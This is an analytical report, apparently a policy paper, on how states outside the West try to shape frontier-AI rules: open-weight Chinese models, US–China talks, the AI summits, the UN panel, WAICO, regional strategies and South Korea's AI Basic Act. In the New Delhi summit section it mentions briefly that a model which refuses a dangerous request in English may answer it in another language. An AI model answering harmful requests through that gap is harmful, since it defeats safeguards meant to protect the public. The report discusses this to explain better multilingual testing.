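Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, though these are some months behind the best American models. A state needs little hardware to run one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 can hold the model, and running it takes a few more. India's shared pool of more than 38,000 processors could run many hundreds of copies. Training such a model from scratch would take far more computing power, and skills that few countries have.

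A downloaded model also gives a government some protection against being cut off. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reports that an American order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 and that Washington withdrew the order within weeks. During that time, a hospital could have kept using a records system built on an open-weight model on its own servers, but not one built on either of the Anthropic models.

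But open-weight models replace American models, not American chips, and they may even make the chips more valuable. In the earlier example, advanced chips were worth 10 to the state, the conditions reduced that value by 3, and the outside option was worth 5. Suppose a free Chinese model makes both advanced chips and the older chips available elsewhere more useful, raising the value of advanced chips to 11 and the outside option to 6. Complying is now worth 8, so the state still complies. It is better off but has no more power over the conditions. Free models give a state leverage over chip rules only if they raise the value of the outside option considerably more than that of the American chips, for example because they run well on Huawei's hardware.

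Adoption of Chinese models is hard to measure. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. That figure is old for this field, and download counts don't distinguish a government building its tax system on a model from a student trying it for an afternoon. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, as it also does at the UN and through WAICO.

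Countries that accept China's offer of open-weight models will depend on China less than if they rented a Chinese service, because Beijing cannot take back weights once they are released. But they will still depend on China for new versions. If the final export catalogue requires approval for new releases, Chinese policy will partly determine what alternative other states have.

### Rules at home

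China regulated generative AI earlier than most countries. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public in China have had to follow national rules. Those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with both a sign that people can see or hear and information embedded in the file.

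Chinese courts are adding rules on liability. A recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a person harmed by it must also show that the provider was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

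China treats the most severe risks less strictly. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses people losing control of AI systems and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but it is guidance that companies can legally ignore. The export draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, which would give legal force to a related concern.

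In Drezner's theory, a market as large as China's should give these rules influence abroad, because foreign companies would adapt to them to sell there. This mostly does not happen with frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have nothing to register and no users there to label content for. The EU, by contrast, can make American developers pay attention to its AI Act because they want European customers.

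Foreign governments could still copy the texts, most likely the rules on labelling. India introduced rules for visible labels and embedded information in February 2026, several months after China's took effect. But the EU had adopted its own labelling duties in 2024, and many governments were worried about fake videos. That shared worry is an obvious alternative explanation, so similar wording and a later date are weak evidence of copying. A drafting record in which officials cited the Chinese measures would be much stronger evidence, but none has come to light. For now, China seems to have adopted these rules early without shaping anyone else's.

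China also has rules meant to stop foreign laws from taking effect inside the country. In spring 2026, when the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In August the justice ministry decided that the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com under its foreign subsidies law was an "improper" use of jurisdiction outside EU borders, as 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026) reports. Yet China's own rare-earth rules of October 2025 claimed jurisdiction over magnets travelling from Germany to Korea. A company subject to two conflicting laws has to break one, and will probably obey the government that can hurt it more.

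### Talking to Washington directly

Only China has a standing negotiation with the United States about frontier AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan. The first formal AI dialogue took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these together as the seventh of eight items, none of which mentions chips.

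The incident channel could be useful if a model did something dangerous that crossed borders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

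Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on chips and data centres. The Straits Times notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings. The two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and to maintain their trade truce (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that no written agreement followed and that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

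China has therefore gained a place in the discussions and some shared language, but there is no sign that talking has loosened any chip controls. Washington suspended a rule as part of the rare-earth truce, when China could stop shipments, but tightened one while the two sides were discussing safety.

#### Would a two-power deal shut everyone else out?

If the talks did produce joint rules for frontier AI, those rules would tend to work under Drezner's theory, and nobody else could offer an alternative. In the bargaining model, states between the two powers get better terms partly because they could turn to the other side, as the Gulf states could turn to Huawei. If Washington and Beijing agreed on who may have advanced chips or the strongest open models, all of these states would lose that option at once and become rule-takers, however well they negotiated.

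The reply is that other states need a text before they can join or amend it, and that only these two can produce one that covers nearly all frontier developers. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, recommends something similar in a volume from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. Li advises starting from the largest areas of common ground and using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms". Li does not say in the article how states outside the small group would have their views included.

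The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other states then won an article committing the parties to negotiate on disarmament, and nearly every country eventually joined, though India refused to sign. But the disarmament article has proved weak, and the treaty kept the drafts' division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not.

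That precedent suggests that a joint text would help other states if they saw a draft before Washington and Beijing had settled what each would give up. The present talks are not set up for that. They began inside trade negotiations, where officials can exchange wording on AI for a tariff cut or a shipment of minerals, so a third state that objected later would be asking both powers to reopen the whole bargain. The incident channel would be easier to share, because the two governments could let other countries send and receive warnings without giving up control over chips. States that host large data centres, such as India and Singapore, would also have incidents of their own to report.

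## Do summits, the UN and the Shanghai organisation give other states a say?

Governments outside the US–China talks can still join AI summits, UN bodies and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. There they have helped move the discussion from the dangers of frontier models towards access, skills and development. None of these forums has changed who may buy advanced chips. The summits have drawn some promises from companies that build frontier models, but the companies can break them without penalty.

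| Forum | Who belongs | Who drafts | How it decides | Binding? | Compute or developers' duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Mainly the host | Each government endorses the text or doesn't | No | Voluntary company promises |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members, with 40 experts on the panel | Assembly negotiators | Assembly votes, and summaries by co-chairs | No | Study and discussion |
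| WAICO | 38 signatories, open to any state | Mainly China | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Unclear | A platform to match supply and demand |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | The country holding the presidency | Consensus | No | Little |
| Council of Europe convention | States that sign and ratify | European governments and invited states | Treaty negotiation | Yes, once in force | Some duties, which each state applies to companies in its own way |
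| African Union, ASEAN and BRICS texts | Members of each group | The members | Mostly consensus | No | Advice and requests |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its declaration, as quoted by Natorski, warned that general-purpose models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. More than half of the 28 countries that signed were non-Western, including China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. The later summits dropped "safety" from their names, and their texts gave more space to who would benefit from AI.

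| Summit | Main concern of the text | Governments that endorsed it | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Severe risks from general-purpose models | 28 and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperation with government testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 and the EU | Limits on risks they consider intolerable |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusion, sustainability and the digital divide | 58, without the US or UK | No new safety limits |
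| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, digital infrastructure and social inclusion | 86, including the US and China | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |

The figures for Paris and New Delhi come from *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion article in Arab News by Nawar, an economist at Cairo University. Nawar describes the Seoul summit as a turn towards practical innovation, but it also produced the most demanding promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, G42 and China's Zhipu, agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. South Korea hosted the summit jointly with the United Kingdom, and some American developers had already published similar policies, so it is hard to say how much of this was South Korea's doing.

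India's clearest achievement as host was to bring the United States back. Nawar argues that Washington refused the Paris statement because it could lead to supranational constraints, and accepted the New Delhi Declaration because it called only for voluntary coordination. That can only be part of the explanation, since the Paris statement wasn't binding either. American relations with India may have mattered as much. The two governments had announced a trade framework that month, and India joined Pax Silica during the summit.

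India also changed what companies promised. Its government announced that Indian and foreign developers would share anonymised data on how people use their models and test them in more languages and settings. A frontier model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in another language, so better testing could improve safety, although these promises would not stop anyone from releasing a model.

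India wanted more attention to development and got it, but few governments object to development, and the declaration requires nothing of them. The promise on languages could become better evidence of India's influence. If American developers start publishing test results in Hindi or Tamil because of what they agreed in New Delhi, India will have slightly changed what frontier developers do.

The Paris summit had already moved away from Bletchley's warnings a year before New Delhi, so India isn't mainly responsible for the summits' weaker focus on safety. Some of the safety work continues outside the declarations. The Bletchley summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, and its second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit.

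South Africa's experience suggests that a host that asks for more may not get it. As president of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2025, it set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The task force and the G20's digital economy working group were meant to produce ministerial declarations, but both ended with chair's statements that kept few of the actions South Africa wanted on solidarity, equality and sustainability, according to Gillwald (2026), in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*. Gillwald, who founded the African policy institute Research ICT Africa, blames American obstruction, threats of funding cuts and the conservatism of other Western governments.

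The rules of the two forums explain some of the difference. A government that dislikes a summit text can decline to sign it, as the United States did in Paris, and the others can still adopt it. The G20 works by consensus, so a few members can reduce a declaration to a statement by the chair. South Africa also couldn't stop the United States from excluding it from the G20 when the United States took over the presidency for 2026.

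### The UN panel and dialogue

Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. But the Assembly can't bind its members on AI or make a company supply chips. In March 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI and development, which the United States proposed, and in July it adopted a second, which China proposed. The Chinese resolution calls for international help with training, infrastructure and other kinds of capacity-building. It is the clearest case of a non-Western state originating a UN text on AI, but wealthy states can comply with it by doing very little.

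That September the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, which includes a Global Digital Compact. Zambia and Sweden led negotiations on the compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on how the two bodies would work, and the Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Developing countries therefore shared in the drafting from the start. Helping to draft an agreement is better evidence of influence than signing one, but a diplomat who leads negotiations has to record what others will accept, which may differ from what their own country wants.

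The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The United States and China together have over 80% of the world's AI compute, but their nationals can hold at most four seats.

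The panel's job is to summarise evidence without telling governments what to do. This could still help a state with no frontier developers, which otherwise has to rely on companies or on American and Chinese officials to explain what the newest models can do. But the panel has no right to inspect a model or a data centre, so it will depend on what developers publish or agree to share.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates every nation needed a seat at the table. Under resolution 79/325, the dialogue's co-chairs write a summary instead of governments negotiating a declaration. This lets every country put its concerns on record, but it doesn't require any of them to make concessions.

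The second session, due in New York in 2027, offers a better opportunity. Its co-chairs are supposed to consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. A developing country that wants a say over compute should probably have its wording ready before those consultations. If the agreed text included its proposal on access to computing and no earlier draft had, the proposal would have had some effect, although the text still wouldn't oblige a chipmaker to sell it chips. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

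The United States rejects the idea behind these bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington opposed any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The United States also voted against the list of panel members in February 2026 but could not stop the appointments. But American companies make most frontier models, and their government has given them no reason to treat the panel's work as more than advice.

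Guterres has also proposed a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy 100,000 chips, about as many as one large training run uses, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or teachers. The ozone treaty's fund was much smaller, but China and India could threaten to produce large amounts of CFCs if donors refused to pay. The countries that would benefit from an AI fund have no comparable threat, so its size depends on the donors' goodwill.

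### Who has joined the Shanghai organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Twelve were Asian and 10 were African, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The Asian signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and the African ones included Ethiopia, South Africa and Kenya. Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela joined from Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia from Europe.

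Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended that week's conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but many did not sign. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed two weeks later: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

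In October, Kazakhstan was the only WAICO member among the 25 signatories of Pax Silica, the American coalition, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. The signatories outside WAICO included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and the UAE. Magliveras does not expect the EU to join WAICO, because it already has its own AI law. These absences leave WAICO short of hardware, since its members probably have little AI compute beyond China's share, which is about 10% of the world total.

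Some commentators see WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia. At least seven of the ten BRICS countries have signed, but India and the UAE, the two with the closest technology ties to Washington, have not. Beijing may have found it easier to start a new organisation than to get India's agreement within BRICS.

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. RUSI reports that Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and that the first opened late because the government was waiting for an American export licence. Kazakhstan plans a data centre complex with 100,000 more processors, including Nvidia's newest. At the Shanghai conference, President Tokayev spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. So far, joining both groups has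 brought Kazakhstan attention from the United States and China without a visible penalty, but it still needs American permission to get the chips.

### Could the members outvote China?

On paper, other states have a say in WAICO, because its governing Council includes every member and each has one vote. According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the founding agreement, the Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided at least two thirds of all members attend.

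With 38 members, the Shanghai organisation would need 26 present to hold a meeting. If exactly 26 came and all voted, 18 could pass a decision and nine could block one. China has no veto and no reserved seat. These rules treat members more equally than those for the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserved seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

The early meetings may be very different, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Russian government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the news agency Tatar-inform reported. No third ratification had come to light by early December. If only one other state joined, China and Russia could form a quorum without it and pass anything they agreed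 on.

The first members will also make decisions that apply to later members. The Council still has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, and to decide how much each member pays. Brazil or Indonesia could therefore gain more influence by ratifying early than by giving a speech at the next conference. States that join later would need a two-thirds majority to change these decisions, unless the Council made its own rules easier to amend.

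Money may give China more influence than its vote does. WAICO will set members' contributions using the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that has ten classes and a separate one for the least developed countries. The Council can also take ability to pay into account. China has by far the largest economy among the members, so it will probably pay the most. WAICO can accept donations from other governments, companies and individuals too, if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A member can withdraw with a year's notice, so China could put pressure on the others by threatening to leave and stop contributing.

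The agreement creates only the Council and a secretariat, with no court or inspectorate, although the Council can set up further bodies. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce legally binding rules without a separate treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to leave WAICO out of its own work. For now, WAICO has no way to enforce its rules on members that ignore them. It also covers only civilian AI.

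China's draft export catalogue would be a good test of whether WAICO members can constrain China. WAICO's founding agreement aims at an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI and encourages members to build an open-source ecosystem together. Three months after the signing, Beijing proposed restricting exports of China's most capable models, and it is unclear how this would affect future open-weight releases. If members asked for a guaranteed exemption and the final catalogue contained one, they would have changed a Chinese rule for frontier AI, unless Beijing had planned the exemption anyway because Chinese developers want foreign users too.

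So far China has mainly offered practical help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists President Xi's promises of 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups, and a weather-warning system in 30 countries. If the training places were spread evenly over some 150 developing economies, each would get fewer than seven a year. One researcher in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful".

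WAICO could help its members get compute through its planned platform for matching supply and demand, where a government that needed processing power might find a Chinese cloud company. This would improve the government's outside option only if China had enough capacity to spare, and Chinese developers already want more chips than Huawei can make.

### Regional texts: borrowed more than lent

Regional organisations give their members more control over the wording, because neither superpower has to approve it. Okolo and Raji describe several of these texts. In July 2024 the African Union, which has 55 members, endorsed a continental AI strategy that dozens of African experts had helped prepare. It groups the risks of AI into four kinds:

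- harm to the environment, including electronic waste, carbon emissions and the water that data centres use
- faults in AI systems, such as bias and failures to protect data
- effects on society, including unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- threats to African values, including the loss of local knowledge and the spread of disinformation.

The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by how dangerous their uses are, so the African Union's strategy is more than a copy of European law. Nine months after the strategy, 49 African states endorsed a declaration at a summit in Rwanda that proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The fund would support start-ups and build infrastructure, making it one of the few regional plans to cover compute. The strategy and the declaration are voluntary, and the fund was only a proposal.

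The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) guide, issued in February 2024, is more practical. It advises companies and governments that a system can run mostly by itself if an error would do little harm, but that people should stay in control of any decision that could do serious harm. The guide includes case studies and templates for assessing risks, so a bank in Vietnam could use it without hiring a consultant. Its seven principles closely resemble the OECD's.

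In Latin America and the Caribbean, the Santiago Declaration of October 2023 adopted all ten of UNESCO's principles on AI ethics and added regional concerns such as the protection of indigenous knowledge. It also led to plans for an intergovernmental AI council. Acharya's idea of norm localisation fits both the declaration and the ASEAN guide.

Provisions that travelled the other way are much harder to find. The Paris summit put "people and the planet" in the title of its statement seven months after the African Union stressed environmental harm in July 2024, but UNESCO's recommendation had already covered the environment in 2021, and France had its own reasons for raising the subject. The African strategy, the New Delhi Declaration and WAICO's agreement all aim to close the gap in access to AI, but so many governments want this that the shared wording isn't evidence of who influenced whom.

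In July 2025, under Brazil's presidency, BRICS leaders issued a statement calling for the UN to take the central role in AI governance. It warned that competing initiatives could widen the "legitimacy gap of global governance on digital matters", in a passage Gillwald quotes. The statement may have had some influence on WAICO, which has promoting convergence with the UN's work as one of its functions. But China had strong reasons to include that function anyway. A new organisation under Chinese leadership looks less like a rival to the UN if its charter defers to the UN, and Guterres came to the signing.

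Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay went beyond regional texts by helping to negotiate a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which was finished in 2024. Japan and Israel also took part and later signed. According to Okolo and Raji, none of the five Latin American countries had signed by July 2025. Developing countries often complain that they are asked to sign texts they didn't write, but these five had helped write this one. Magliveras reported in August 2026 that no state had ratified the convention.

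The convention will bind the states that ratify it, but each can decide how to apply it to private companies. It does not regulate chips. The five countries were present and had the opportunity to change something, but it would take a record of their amendments to show whether they did.

### Are national and regional strategies the best response?

Okolo and Raji explain the weak position of the Global Majority as a cycle. A country without computing power, money or enough trained researchers can't build leading models. The companies and governments that can build them also set the standards, either formally or by selling the product everyone uses. Other countries then adopt systems and rules designed for different conditions, and the profits and expertise go abroad, so those countries are no stronger when the next rules are discussed. Okolo and Raji illustrate the starting gap with figures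 showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries are online, against 67% worldwide.

In their view, being invited to a meeting or asked to sign a finished agreement doesn't break this cycle. They want these countries to originate agreements, and they present national and regional strategies as "potential avenues" for doing so. A national strategy lets a government decide what it wants before a larger power offers it a template. A regional strategy adds shared experts, infrastructure and negotiating positions. For example, the 14 Pacific countries they discuss probably couldn't each staff an AI regulator, but might manage to staff one together.

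The argument is strong for rules on how governments, banks and hospitals use AI, where local conditions matter and local regulators have power. It is less convincing for frontier AI. An African strategy can set conditions for an African hospital that buys a model, but it has no power over the lab that trained the model unless that lab needs the African market.

Schoemaker, a researcher in Geneva, argues that the competing offers facing most of the world's governments leave them free only to choose a bloc. Within two weeks in July 2026, the UN opened its dialogue, China launched WAICO, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded American standards body to vet frontier models before release. Pax Silica was already running, and Schoemaker argues that it already decides who may buy compute.

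That last claim gives Pax Silica too much credit. Singapore is a member and still needs licences, as do Brazil and Indonesia, which signed the WAICO agreement. But this strengthens the objection to open forums, because if neither coalition protects its members from a chip rule, a non-binding UN text is unlikely to do so. Cai and Guan likewise found that developing countries have the most say where the rules are least binding.

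Kazakhstan's double membership is some evidence that states don't have to pick a bloc. A government could also use the open forums to prepare demands for the closed ones. The UN panel can provide independent evidence, and a regional body can combine several countries' requests into one. This costs little compared with building a chip industry, and it would supply the drafting skill most of these states lack when the US government asks for comments.

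ASEAN has an unusually good chance to try it. Four of the five countries that the American rule of November 2026 added to the licence list are members (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand). They could propose a common method for checking who rents chips in their data centres, much as the ASEAN guide offers templates for assessing risk, and submit it before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. Singapore has offered such checks on its own, which might win it better terms than its neighbours get, so a joint proposal would have to offer Singapore more than that.

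## Do national laws outside the West reach the companies that build frontier models?

Apart from China, which has its own developers, only South Korea clearly has a law in force that reaches frontier model developers. Since January 2026, the law has put safety duties on the developers of very powerful models, wherever they are based, but its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Japan relies on guidance and government purchasing. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted stricter laws but haven't passed them.

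### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of these rules. It covers twenty jurisdictions that have influence in AI markets or diplomacy but no frontier developer. Seven are Western: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the EU. The table below lists the other thirteen.

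The researchers looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing risks that could do serious harm to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models, or verifying what developers say about them
- banning particular uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents, such as deaths or lasting damage to critical infrastructure.

The researchers who built the dataset used the same search terms everywhere and asked outside experts to check the results. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence". The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Ordinary lists of AI laws don't distinguish a country that has no rule from one that nobody has examined.

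| Non-Western jurisdiction | Areas covered | Strongest text in force |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4 | AI Basic Act and its decree |
| Brazil | 4 | Criminal law, and binding resolutions on courts and elections |
| India | 4 | Rules for online intermediaries |
| Singapore | 4 | Three laws, two of them limited to one sector |
| Japan | 4 | Government guidance |
| Kenya | 4 | A national strategy and a code of practice |
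| UAE | 3 | Data protection rules in a Dubai financial zone |
| Israel | 3 | Government guidance |
| Taiwan | 2 or 3 | Two laws, each limited to one sector |
| Chile | 3, all in a bill | None |
| Nigeria | 2, all in a bill | None |
| Peru | 1 | A criminal statute |
| South Africa | 0 | None |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions act in at least three areas according to the paper's abstract, but the figure in its conclusion is fifteen. The difference may come from Taiwan, which has evaluation rules according to the paper's main table but none according to the text.

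Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Six of the thirteen non-Western jurisdictions (Japan, Israel, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa) have none.

The abstract also states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the chapter on evaluation lists Article 30 of South Korea's act as a binding provision that applies to model developers. So either no non-Western jurisdiction has such a duty, or only South Korea does.

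Most of the rules govern people who use AI. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use and only 24 ban a capability. A regulator can test for a dangerous capability before a model is released, but can detect a forbidden use only after someone has tried it. Two thirds of the evaluation provisions (90 of 136) let an organisation assess itself. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

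The survey has important limits. It covers only civilian rules, not defence or national security. It also records what texts require rather than what people do, so it probably understates the force of official guidance in Japan and the UAE. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and a bank in the UAE that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. Claude Opus, an AI model, helped extract 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated texts, though a researcher checked each one against the source. The survey's four areas come partly from EU law, so the EU was likely to score well.

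Since the search ended on 30 July 2026, Australia has begun work on a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026).

### South Korea: a real duty and a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A company with no office or server in the country still has to comply, as 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explains. A foreign developer of a frontier model would go through these steps:

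1. Measure the training run. The safety duties can apply once it reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its risks are.
2. Manage the risks. The company may have to write a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).
3. Appoint an agent in Korea, if it is big enough. It needs one if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, if its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or if it averaged a million Korean users a day over three months. Some earlier fines under the act also trigger the duty.
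4. Send the results of its safety measures to the ministry through the agent. If the agent breaks the law in doing this work, the law treats the breach as the company's own.

The compute threshold is not especially high for 2026. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model anywhere yet met the standard, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* predicted that very few ever would. That prediction looks doubtful now, although the two other tests could still exclude some models.

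The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but not under Korea's safety duties.

#### What happens if a company refuses

In Korea, a company that fails to appoint an agent faces a fine of 20 million won, whether it is the first offence or the third. The maximum fine for any offence is 30 million won, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of a year's sales. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for the same company is 1,000 times Korea's maximum.

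Even these fines do not start until 22 January 2027, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. In the meantime, the ministry can still investigate, order corrections and suspend a service that it considers a threat to safety. Suspension would hurt a developer far more than the fine, but it would also cut off Korean customers, so the government would probably hesitate to suspend a service over missing paperwork.

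More than six months after the act took effect, only Anthropic had registered an agent, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). The ministry was in working contact with other foreign developers and planned to meet them before the end of the year to press for formal registration. If those developers register only after the fines begin, even a small penalty will have had some effect. Korea will have to decide whether to use its stronger powers if they still don't register.

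Korea is also using an older law, its e-commerce consumer protection act. On 18 November 2026 its Fair Trade Commission told large overseas platforms, including Google and OpenAI, to appoint legal representatives under the act by 21 January (Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). These representatives will handle consumer disputes and regulators' questions. The commission can investigate companies that don't comply, but a consumer agency has little reason to examine whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

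#### Pressure from American industry

American groups tried to change the Korean rules before they took effect. The technology trade group CCIA (2025) objected to the draft decree's transparency duties and to how it identified "high-impact" systems, meaning those used in sensitive fields. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF asked the government to drop the revenue and user triggers for foreign companies. According to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025), the ministry kept the decree largely as drafted but promised flexible enforcement and a pause in fines.

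So Korea kept the law's text, including those triggers, but delayed enforcement. Korean companies also wanted leniency, so the delay is not clear evidence of American influence. The US government now tells exporters to check whether they comply before launching a product in Korea (International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*), which is modest evidence that the law affects foreign companies' plans.

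Korea's AI Basic Act may soon change. A Korean lawyer complained in November that it was still unclear which company bears which duty (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Ten days earlier, the national AI strategy council had decided to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

Korea borrowed less from Europe than the similarities between their laws suggest. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the act as following the EU and Colorado laws because all three regulate AI by risk. Like Korea, the EU also requires foreign providers to appoint representatives, but Korean telecoms and privacy laws had already required local agents for years. Korea's compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> matches American rules, not the EU's.

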